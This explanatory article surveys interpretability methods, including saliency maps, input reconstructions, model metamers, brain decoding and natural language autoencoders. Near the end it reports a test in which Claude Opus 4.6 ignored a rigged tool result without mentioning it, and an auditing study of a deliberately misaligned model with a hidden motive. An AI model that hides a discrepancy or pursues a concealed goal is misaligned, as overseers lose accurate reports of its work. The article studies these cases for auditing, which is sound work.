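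Zhou and colleagues also found that maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This is a problem when a model gives a negative answer because something is missing. Even a perfect map for a hue change would only have outlined the right part of the bird. Someone looking at a highlighted wing would probably think of its shape or markings, not a slight shift in hue.

One possible solution is to score each property separately. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation, so that a map could give importance to lightness alone. They darkened half the training photographs of animals and lightened half those of vehicles. The model learned to rely on lightness, and its AUC fell from 97% to 64% when lightness no longer predicted the label. But for four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended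 mainly on how bright the test photograph was, regardless of what the model had learned, so it was not a reliable sign that the model used lightness.

Heatmaps may also direct people's attention away from properties like these. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw heatmaps talked more about legs, tails and outlines when explaining a classifier's behaviour, while those who didn't see them talked more about colour and background. This suggests that highlighting parts encourages people to explain the output in terms of parts, though it doesn't establish which group was right about the classifier.

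A heatmap of a cat's flank would look much the same whether the model used the outline or the fur. Researchers therefore use other methods to study the long-disputed role of texture in image classification. A widely cited claim holds that image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely mainly on texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested this directly by suppressing shape, texture or colour throughout an image and measuring the effect. It found that these classifiers depended most on local shape, while models for satellite and aerial images were very sensitive to texture. The suppression was imperfect, because removing one property always affects the others a little.

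Word order causes a similar problem in text. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words in the inputs of classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. On many standard tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct answers stayed the same. The contribution of each word was almost unchanged too, so a heatmap of the original sentence would give little sign that the order was irrelevant. People would see the important words highlighted in a grammatical sentence and naturally read them in context. Showing the same scores on the shuffled sentence would make it obvious that word order had little effect on the model's answer.

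### Detail that never reached the model

A heatmap can also mislead when the person sees a sharper input than the model received. For example, hospitals take chest X-rays at high resolution, but many classifiers work with images only 224 pixels wide. In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023), Wollek, Hyska and colleagues trained the same type of network on X-rays of five sizes. They then drew a box around each bright area of the Grad-CAM map and checked whether it matched the box marking the disease.

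The smallest abnormalities were nodules. Their boxes averaged about 74 pixels on each side in a 1024-pixel image, or about 19 pixels when the image is resized to a width of 256 and less than 5 at a width of 64.

| Image width in pixels | AUC for nodules | Nodules matched by the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66.9% | 0 of 18 |
| 128 | 71.9% | 0 of 18 |
| 256 | 76.1% | 0 of 18 |
| 512 | 78.0% | 5 of 18 |
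| 1024 | 80.3% | 11 of 18 |

The 256-pixel model received an image in which the nodule was a nearly invisible smudge. If a radiologist sees the model's heatmap over the full-size X-ray, the nodule is clearly visible but the map highlights somewhere else, so the model seems to have overlooked it. The model still detected nodules better than chance, and Wollek and colleagues conclude that low resolution forces models to rely on misleading clues elsewhere in the image.

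The zeros probably overstate the problem. Grad-CAM maps are coarser for smaller images, and a heatmap box more than ten times the size of the nodule couldn't count as a match even if the nodule was inside it. A poor match also doesn't always mean the model used the wrong evidence. For enlarged hearts, the 1024-pixel model matched the marked area less often than the 256-pixel model (54% against 96%), although their AUCs were almost identical. The 1024-pixel model's maps highlighted the correct region but covered only part of the heart. Removing the nodules from the X-rays and measuring the change in output would be a better test of whether the low-resolution models used them.

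Vohra and Xu's tests with printed codes showed that current models still have the resolution problem. A heatmap over one of the larger test images would show sharp letters that the model received as blurs.

Text has a milder version of this mismatch, because the tokens a language model receives determine the spelling but don't present it letter by letter. *CharBench* (2025) tested leading models on counting and locating letters within words, and their average accuracy on some of the tasks was only 43.6% and 32.3%. The problem has persisted even as models have improved greatly in other abilities. The magazine *The Argument* reports that Google's AI Overview still finds P's in "Google".

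Tokens explain only some of the errors. In *CharBench*, models did worse at locating a letter when it was inside a longer token, but counting errors had more to do with the word's length and how often the letter appeared. A heatmap that coloured each letter separately would suggest the model had received the letters one by one. Colouring whole tokens would be more accurate, but it wouldn't explain most of the counting errors.

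## Is information discarded, or kept and not used?

The case for reconstructions depends on the premise that a model loses part of its input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) put that premise in doubt for language models. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, they proved that a standard language model almost never gives two different prompts exactly the same representation. A function is *injective* if it never gives two different inputs the same output.

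Several components of a language model merge inputs, but the model as a whole can still keep different prompts distinct. One common step, for example, subtracts the average from a list of numbers, which makes (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) identical. Two prompts merge at this step only if the numbers they produce differ by exactly the same amount in every position. Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so there are only finitely many up to a given length, and possibly no two of them meet such a condition. Researchers often assume that language models aren't injective because they have components like this, but that doesn't follow.

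### Why two prompts almost never merge

The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current chatbots. In these models, the representation at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The theorem concerns the *last-token state*, the final representation at the prompt's last token, which the model uses to predict the next token.

The proof requires a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length, and model components that are real-analytic, which is a strict form of smoothness. The model must also start from random parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, and then train for a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, any two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one.

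In the two-patch example, suppose the model computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* instead of the plain mean. The inputs (0.8, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.6) then give results that differ by 0.2(*w*₁ − *w*₂), so they merge only if the two weights are equal. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the pairs of equal weights form a line. This line has *measure zero*, meaning that a point chosen at random from the plane has no chance of landing on it. The plain mean lies on this line because both its weights are 0.5.

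Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between a transformer's last-token states for two different prompts as a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. To rule out the first case, they construct one choice of parameters that separates the prompts, by making the model attend almost entirely to the first token that differs. Randomly initialized parameters therefore separate the prompts with probability one. Training preserves this because a gradient step can't collapse a region with volume into a set of measure zero.

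The argument depends on the number of prompts being finite. If *a* and *b* can take any value between 0 and 1, every choice of weights gives some pairs of inputs the same result. If each can take only 256 values, as in an ordinary digital image, random weights almost surely give all 65,536 combinations different results, although some of these are extremely close together.

This doesn't mean image models are also injective. Many of them contain ReLUs, which aren't smooth in the required sense. Resizing may also remove detail from an image before the model receives it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe extending the result to vision transformers as an open problem.

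### Looking for collisions

They also searched for collisions in six language models, some in several sizes. They took 100,000 prompts from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other text, and compared the last-token states of all 5 billion pairs. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

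For two of the models, they then took the ten prompts with the most similar states and added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again none collided. The tests still cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompt pairs. One of the models has over 34 billion pairs of single-token prompts alone.

Someone could build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. A more common exception to the theorem is *quantisation*, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory. Rounding isn't smooth, so the proof doesn't apply. Still, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of three models to 8 and 4 bits. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models after rounding the numbers they compute, instead of their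 weights, to 8 bits.

On a real computer, some different prompts must produce the same state. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, they can form at most 2^65,536 states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than states. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this hardly affects the result for ordinary text, but the strict guarantee holds only for numbers of unlimited precision.

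### Recovering the prompt

If every prompt produces different states, it should be possible to work out the prompt from its states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers the prompt one token at a time.

Suppose the vocabulary is "a", "b" and "c", and the prompt is "a b". The state at the first position depends only on the first token. SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" separately, and only "a" produces the observed state. The state at the second position depends on both tokens, but SIPIT has already recovered the first. It tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" matches. This takes at most six checks.

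The number of checks is at most the prompt length times the vocabulary size. For a 20-token prompt in GPT-2, that is about a million, while trying whole prompts could take 50,000²⁰. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in an average of 28 seconds each. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

SIPIT needs the states at every position in the prompt. The last-token state identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering the prompt efficiently from that state to future work. This limit matters because the state at each position starts from that position's token and so tends to keep a fairly direct trace of it. Recovering a word from its own state doesn't show that the word affected the state at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

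Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried another approach on GPT-2, also using the states at every position. Their method starts from a vector that needn't belong to any token, adjusts it until the model's state matches the observed one, and then tests the nearest real tokens. Testing up to 2,000 tokens per position recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. Testing up to 10,000, with twice as many adjustment steps, recovered 97.5%.

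Most of the failures were common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. The search almost always recovered words with more content correctly. GPT-2 had kept the information about words like "of" and "the", but the search stopped too early to recover it. Someone who saw only the first set of results might have concluded that GPT-2 discards these words. On the same kind of prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and was at least 27 times faster.

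### Different, but barely

For a language model, then, a perfect reconstruction is the prompt itself, so it doesn't show what the model ignores.

But exact recovery requires only that two states differ, however slightly. Suppose the weights in the two-patch model are 0.501 and 0.499. The original patches now give 0.6004 and two equal patches of 0.6 give 0.6, so the edge is recoverable in principle. However, the model labels an input "bright" whenever the result is above 0.3, so a difference of 0.0004 almost never changes the label.

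Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore work with the looser kind of preimage, setting an explicit limit *ε* on the distance between representations. If *x*₀ is the original input, *f* gives the representation and *D* measures distance, the *ε-preimage* is

{*x* : *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*₀)) ≤ *ε*}

In the two-patch model with the new weights, the equal patches belong to the set if *ε* is 0.001 but not if it is 0.0001.

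Huang and colleagues find members of the set by training a decoder to generate inputs from a representation. They add noise to vary the results, then run each generated input through the original model and discard those outside the threshold. The decoder could still miss some kinds of input, and in one study they looked for such gaps by enumerating inputs directly.

They tested the method on a small transformer that counts letters. It receives a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and has to predict how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar, here 8. The model was right 99.53% of the time. They measured distance as the length of the difference between two representations divided by the length of the original one, and set *ε* to 0.1.

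In one string, the letter to count was g, which occurred three times. Huang and colleagues first looked at the representation of the g after the bar, partway through the first layer. In all the inputs in its ε-preimage, g was the letter to count, but some contained three g's and others four. By the end of the layer, the preimage contained only strings with three g's, so this layer had made the count much more distinct.

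In the second layer, the model copies information from the g to the colon, where it makes its prediction. In the ε-preimage of the colon's representation, the count is still three, but the letter can be c, m or something else. The model has copied the count but lost most of the information about which letter it was. Huang and colleagues note that some of that information remains, as the injectivity theorem would lead us to expect.

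Showing several of these strings side by side would make a good explanation, because a reader would see the letter change while the count stayed the same. Neither the raw input nor a single reconstruction can show this. If the decoder returned one string with three m's, a reader might think the model had mistaken g for m.

The threshold *ε* is a weak point because Huang and colleagues adjust it until the inputs in the set have something coherent in common, so what counts as discarded depends partly on the value they choose. They treat the results as hypotheses and test them with *activation patching*, which replaces part of the model's internal computation with the corresponding part from a different input. They changed one character in the string, ran the model on the changed string, and inserted the information it had collected at the target letter or at the colon into the original run.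 Either replacement alone accounted for the whole change in the prediction, which confirmed that the model gets the count by the route they had proposed.

### What a limited reader can get out

A threshold on distance treats all readers alike, but some can extract information that others can't. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages that reveal an opponent's plans. In standard information theory, the messages carry a lot of information about the plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, even though they are useless to anyone else.

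Xu and colleagues define *usable information* relative to a set *V* of prediction methods that the reader can apply:

*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

*X* is what the reader sees and *Y* is what the reader wants to know. *H_V*(*Y*) measures how badly the best method in *V* predicts *Y* without seeing *X*, and *H_V*(*Y* | *X*) measures how badly the best method does after seeing *X*. Both are averages of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the method assigned to the correct answer. Usable information is the improvement from seeing *X*, or *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*).

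Suppose two patches are each either black or white, with all four combinations equally likely, and a reader has to predict whether there is an edge between them. Without seeing the patches, the best prediction is 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. A reader that can only add up weighted brightnesses does no better after seeing them, because an edge can be black then white or white then black. For this reader, the patches contain no usable information about the edge. If the size of the difference between the patches is computed first, the same reader can predict the edge perfectly from it, so it has 1 bit of usable information.

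Processing can therefore create usable information, just as decrypting a message does. It can also make information less usable without removing it from the representation. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) studied how Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, represents depth, or distance from the camera. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted values, estimated depth with an average error of 0.074 from the first layer of Qwen3-VL's language model and 0.907 from the last. But a small neural network could still estimate depth from the last layer with an error of 0.074.

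A decoder that reconstructs inputs is usually powerful, so the picture it makes from the last layer may show depth clearly even if the model's remaining steps can't extract it. Even when a simple probe can extract the information, the model may not use it, because its remaining steps are a fixed calculation that may ignore information that would be easy to use.

### Models that do worse than their own representations

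The clearest evidence that models leave information unused comes from *vision-language models*, which feed an image encoder's output into a language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared these models' answers with what could be read directly from their image encoders, on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The complete models did much worse than their encoders, often scoring close to chance.

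In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that visual detail gets lost on its way through the language model, by training probes at every layer. The probes were about as accurate as the image encoder. To test whether badly worded questions were to blame, they learned extra input vectors to add to the prompt, but this helped only a little. When they retrained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately, retraining the language model helped most, which suggests that it had been using the visual information poorly.

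*VLMs Need Words* offers an explanation for this. In one of its tests, a model saw a marked shape in one image and had to find it among four shapes in another. Some shapes were familiar, such as stars and circles, and others were random squiggles. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 29.0% of the time on the squiggles, compared with 25% for guessing.

Instead of using the model's answer, the researchers then took its internal vectors for a small square around each shape and picked the option whose vectors were most similar to those of the marked shape. In the best layer, this was right 74.2% of the time. *VLMs Need Words* attributes the gap to the model's reliance on names. After the researchers taught the model to call the squiggles by ordinary words such as "cup" and "anchor", its accuracy rose to 86.0%. Training it directly on the matching task raised accuracy to 98.7% on new squiggles and about 99%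 on simple mazes, a kind of shape it hadn't trained on.

However, the 45-point gap exaggerates how much information the model had when it answered. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, points out that in this kind of comparison the readout is given each shape's location, while the model has to find the shapes itself. In Zhang's version of the task, the correct option is also an exact copy of the marked shape, so the comparison mostly detects identical pixels. It works almost perfectly on the image encoder's output, before the language model processes it.

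Zhang therefore trained a probe that sees only the representation at the position where the model gives its answer. These were the results for squiggles:

| Model | Model's answers | Probe at the answer position | Comparison of marked regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 31% | 36% | 93–100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41% | 64% | 100% |

For the smaller model, most of the gap disappears, so the result of the comparison had mostly failed to reach the point where the model answers. The larger model has a real gap, and correcting for its preferences among the four answer letters didn't close it. But naming the shapes raised both the model's accuracy and the probe's and left the gap about the same, which casts doubt on the idea that information goes unused because the shapes lack names. The two studies worded their questions differently, so their accuracies aren't directly comparable.

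Other studies have found unused information. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) report that for a third of the questions in one art-style test, a model held the correct visual information but didn't express it in its answer. They also found that some information was lost. The image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision did worse on all six of their tasks than it had before it was trained as part of that model. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) examined whether errors in two models, across three visual attributes, came from missing evidence or from a failure to use it, and found that failure to use it was the main problem.

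A representation can also lack something that the model later recovers. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied whether models could identify parts of animals, such as a cat's ear. They prevented the image encoder from combining the patches showing the part with the rest of the picture, which made those patches much harder to identify. The language model largely made up for this by drawing on the surrounding patches itself. When the researchers blocked that too, performance collapsed. A reconstruction from the ear's patches alone, taken straight after the encoder, might therefore understate what the model eventually recovers.

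### The same picture from very different numbers

Reconstructions can also hide changes in the representation. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) took the numbers that a network computes from a photograph, added random noise, and searched for an image that would produce the noisy numbers. They measured the change by *correlation distance*, which is 1 minus the correlation between two sets of numbers. In the early and middle layers of VGG19, an image classifier, they could add noise up to a distance of 0.7, which left a correlation of only 0.3 with the true numbers, and still recover an image within 0.1 of the original.

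Onoo and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. One of the layers they used holds about five times as many numbers as the photograph, so many of those numbers carry overlapping information. Random noise affects each number differently, and few natural changes to the image would produce the same pattern, so the search settles on something close to the original. They found similar results in early and middle layers of DINOv2 and early layers of CLIP, and they also tested language models.

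They take the results to support a broader definition, in which a representation of an image is any set of numbers from which someone can recover the image. This is a sensible way to study what a network stores, but it leaves out how the stored content affects the output. Two sets of numbers may give the same reconstruction but have quite different effects on the network's later layers. A sharp reconstruction is therefore weak evidence about which features of the representation drove the output.

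Averaging two patches gives many inputs the same representation, whereas in the layers that Onoo and colleagues studied, many possible representations lead back to one input. A reconstruction can fail to distinguish cases for either reason, and you can't tell which from its appearance.

### Testing whether a model uses what it retains

Editing the photograph, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag on the horse pictures, can show that the output depends on something in the image. But the model may store a detail in several places, and editing the photograph changes all of them. Testing whether the model uses the information shown in a particular reconstruction requires changing the representation itself.

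In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. Closer objects usually appear lower in a picture, but the researchers made computer-generated scenes in which the closer object appeared higher. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly in only 42.8% of these scenes, which is worse than guessing. Yet a linear probe could read the correct order from the model's representations of the two objects in 99.0% of the same scenes. They had trained the probe on other scenes, where neither height nor size indicated which object was closer.

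They then strengthened the depth signal. They shifted the representation of the object that the model already represented as closer further in the direction the probe associated with "closer", and shifted the other object's representation the opposite way. This never used the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4%, while shifts in random directions had no such effect. The later stages of the model could therefore respond to the depth signal, but misleading cues often overrode it at its normal strength.

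The same change raised Gemma-4-12B's accuracy only from 34.0% to 37.6%. On real photographs, the gains for Qwen3-VL-8B were much smaller, and Gemma's accuracy fell. A signal that is easy to read may therefore strongly influence one model and hardly affect another.

In Zhang's squiggle experiments, by contrast, removing the signal that the probe had found, or making it two or four times stronger, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Pushing the representation towards a particular answer letter had more effect, so the model could respond to changes at that point. The probe had found the right answer in a form that the model didn't use.

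In a second task, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find the same point in two photographs of one scene, and it was right 77% of the time. Removing the probe's signal made no difference there either, although the model was plainly using visual information, so it must have reached the answer another way. If removing one copy of a detail has no effect, the model didn't depend on that copy, but it may still have used the detail.

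Zhang found part of that other route in 32 of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions. These heads let the second image draw on the first. When Zhang scrambled which parts of the first image they drew on but kept the total attention the same, accuracy fell by about 18 points on the squiggles and 32 on the photographs. Scrambling other sets of heads in the same way lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

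An intervention can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the detail under test. When Zhang blocked the 32 heads completely instead of scrambling them, accuracy on the squiggles fell by 17.4 points, a drop similar to the one from scrambling. But in about half the cases, blocking pushed the model's internal values outside their normal range, and in the remaining cases accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Scrambling mostly kept the values within that range, and when it did, accuracy fell just as much as it did overall. The scrambling result is therefore much better evidence that the model used these heads to compare the images.

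The wording of an explanation should reflect which of these tests was done. If a street scene reconstructed from one layer shows a legible number plate, the caption can say that the plate was recoverable from that layer. Saying that the model used the plate requires evidence that altering that part of the representation changed the output and that an equally large change elsewhere did not.

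## Does a reconstruction show the model or the decoder?

*Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph of a grey Christmas hat beside a reconstruction in which the hat is red. A large decoder made the reconstruction from the last layer of an image encoder. The paper's own decoder, about a fifth of the size, worked from an earlier layer and kept the hat grey. Christmas hats are usually red, so the large decoder probably filled in the usual colour because it couldn't recover the real one from the last layer.

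Someone who sees only the reconstruction can't tell that the red is a guess. When a representation fits many inputs, the decoder's prior determines which one it returns. A decoder with a weak prior may return an input that the model treats like the original but that a person can't recognise. A strong prior makes the result recognisable, but some of what the person recognises may come from the decoder.

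### Pictures made with almost no prior

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) removed nearly all of the prior. In human vision research, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical to people, such as two mixtures of light that appear the same yellow. A *model metamer* is an input whose representation at a chosen layer nearly matches that of a natural image, whatever the input looks like to a person.

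To make a metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded the numbers that the network computed from a photograph at the chosen layer. They then started from white noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to match these numbers, as in Mahendran and Vedaldi's search but without the penalty on unnatural images. They kept the result only if its numbers were far closer to the photograph's than those of two random training images are to each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

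Twenty-two people viewed the metamers and chose one of 16 categories for each. They recognised metamers from deeper layers less often, and at the latest layers of all five networks their accuracy was close to chance, about 6%. The networks themselves recognised these metamers as easily as the original photographs, though many look like static. The pattern was similar for five networks trained on larger datasets and for two networks that recognise spoken words.

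The two-patch example shows where the static comes from. The model keeps only the mean brightness, 0.6. Suppose the starting noise has a left patch of 0.1 and a right patch of 0.7, for a mean of 0.4. Changing either patch has the same effect on the mean, so gradient descent raises both by 0.2 and stops at (0.3, 0.9). The large difference between the patches is left over from the starting noise, because the search only matches the mean.

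If a late-layer metamer of a dog photograph looks like static, the network's later layers would treat the static and the photograph almost identically. It doesn't mean that the network represents a dog as static. The metamer is accurate and reveals something rather alarming about the network, but it gives a person little idea of what the network responded to in the photograph.

How well people recognised one network's metamers correlated closely with how well other networks did. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. Changes to a network's training or design made its metamers easier to recognise, but late-layer metamers were still much harder to recognise than natural images in every network they tested.

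### Making metamers recognisable

If each network has its own blind spots, matching several networks at once should produce clearer pictures. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. Their search runs for 40,000 steps and switches from one network to the next every ten. With a group of four convolutional networks, it produced recognisable images even from late layers. It didn't with a single convolutional network, a single vision transformer or a group of standard vision transformers. A group of adversarially trained transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks often mislabelled.

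Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with about 25 other networks instead of people. On average, these networks labeled the late-layer metamers correctly 42% of the time, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

In this method, the extra networks work like a prior, since each one rules out images that would satisfy only the others. The resulting image is easier to read but less specific to any one network. Someone trying to explain one network's mistake gets a picture of what four networks have in common, which may not show the peculiarity that caused the mistake.

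*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a more conventional prior, an image generator trained on natural pictures. It searches for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image at one layer but keep the response of a chosen output unit, such as the one for "cup". In a test with 25 people and 12 categories, images made by varying a late layer of a standard network were easier to recognise than those made by varying a middle layer or the pixels. For an adversarially trained version of the network, the order was reversed.

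The result for the standard network seems to contradict Feather and colleagues, but their metamers have to match every number in a layer, whereas Tausani and colleagues only try to preserve the response of one output unit. In one test on the adversarially trained network, that response still fell by 34% on average. Tausani and colleagues also suggest that their generator strongly biases the search towards natural images. That could explain why the images are recognisable at all, but not why the order differs between the two networks, since they used the same generator for both.

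### When the generator supplies the picture

Neuroscience offers the clearest examples of a prior that is too strong. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024), the representation is a scan of a person's brain activity as they look at a picture. Recent methods translate the scan into features that describe the picture's content, and a text-to-image generator then draws a picture from those features. The results can look very good.

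Shirakawa and colleagues tested two of these methods on a dataset whose test pictures shared no categories with the training pictures. The reconstructions still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape, the methods produced a realistic picture that looked quite different from it. An older method, which searches for an image that matches features predicted from the scan, gave less polished but more faithful results on both datasets.

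One of the original studies had generated five images for each test picture and kept the one most similar to what the person had seen. Shirakawa and colleagues then did the same with brain data shuffled so that it no longer corresponded to any picture, and they still got convincing matches. Some of the resemblance came from choosing the best of five, which requires knowing the right answer. The rest came from the generator and the dataset's limited variety of scenes.

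*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images, describes how the generator's output moves towards its typical picture for the inferred category as the signal gets weaker. The picture stays just as sharp, so a viewer can't tell from its quality that the signal was weak.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the problem as a ratio:

Λ = Pr(convincing | genuine) / Pr(convincing | not genuine)

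A convincing reconstruction is good evidence only if Λ is large, where Λ is the probability of a convincing picture with a useful signal divided by the probability without one. Suppose genuine reconstructions look convincing 90% of the time, and the generator produces a convincing picture 2% of the time without any useful signal. Λ is then 45. If researchers generate 20 pictures and show the best, the chance of getting at least one convincing picture without a useful signal rises to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so Λ can't be higher than about 3. Sharpening the picture doesn't help, because any information about the original has to come through the recorded signal.

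Layers of an image network usually contain far more information than a brain scan and have no measurement noise, so a decoder has less to invent. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) decodes an encoder's representation with a diffusion model and produces pictures very close to the originals. But the red hat shows that a decoder can still invent details, and these are harder to suspect when almost all of the picture is right.

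### Reconstruction in words

A reconstruction can also be a written description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduced a method for writing one, the natural language autoencoder, which has two parts. The *verbaliser* receives a language model's representation at one layer and one token, and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* estimates the original representation from those paragraphs alone.

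The verbaliser and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the language model under study. A language model normally starts by looking up a vector for each token of its prompt. The verbaliser's prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the software inserts the representation where that vector belongs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its state at the last token into a guess at the representation.

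Training reduces the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *h* is the representation, *z* is the verbaliser's text and *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's guess. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a better guess.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. During the main training, a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style of these summaries.

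The *fraction of variance explained* measures the autoencoder's accuracy. It is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's average error to the average error from always guessing the mean representation. If those errors are 3 and 10, the fraction is 0.7. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the preparation and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for three Claude models.

The verbaliser plays the same role as an image decoder. Its prior is what a language model has learned about the text people tend to write, and this prior is very strong.

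### Invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of this line suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end the next line with "rabbit", and the model did. But the text also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt.

Such errors are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that 64% of those about its general theme were true, but only 24% of those about specific details were. Many false claims were close to the truth, such as those naming a historical source that fitted the subject but didn't appear in the passage. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. A decline might have been expected, because deleting a true claim from a description tended to harm the reconstruction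 more than deleting a false one.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. This measure compares claims only with the text, so it might also count an accurate claim about what the model was planning as unsupported.

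The same descriptions were informative enough that another language model, seeing only the description, could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten options 97% to 99% of the time. An example from Lek and colleagues helps explain how both results can be true. The passage says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives the real name as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader can still tell that the passage is about someone's real name, and two of the surnames resemble Grizzell. A reconstructor can use both clues, even though a person who believes the description learns a false name.

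Dingeto (2026) found more evidence of this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, an audit of 1,517 specific claims from one of the released autoencoders. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims, though the true figure is probably higher because the test often missed information known to be in the representation. Rewording the description made little difference, while hiding its main words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject. Dingeto also found that specific facts were much harder than the subject to recover from the representation itself. The verbaliser probably filled in many of the details on its own.

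### The tool result that Claude ignored

The method can still produce useful leads. During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a tool. They had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number.

The transcript, the raw input, shows the 492 and the answer 491 but not how the model got from one to the other. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. The text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

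They checked the explanation with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how much each feature inside a model contributes to an output. A feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model read the problem, before it used the tool. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on the tool's 492, but more strongly on this earlier result.

A person could have guessed the same story from the transcript, and a verbaliser might have too. The graph doesn't depend on the verbaliser's text, so it gives separate evidence that the model had computed 491 in advance. It gives much less evidence about whether "deception" is a good description of what happened.

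The verbaliser gave researchers another lead when early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Its text mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, so researchers looked for, and found, training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one. Anthropic reads the descriptions for their general themes and uses other methods to try to confirm what they suggest.

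### Accurate reconstructions from false statements

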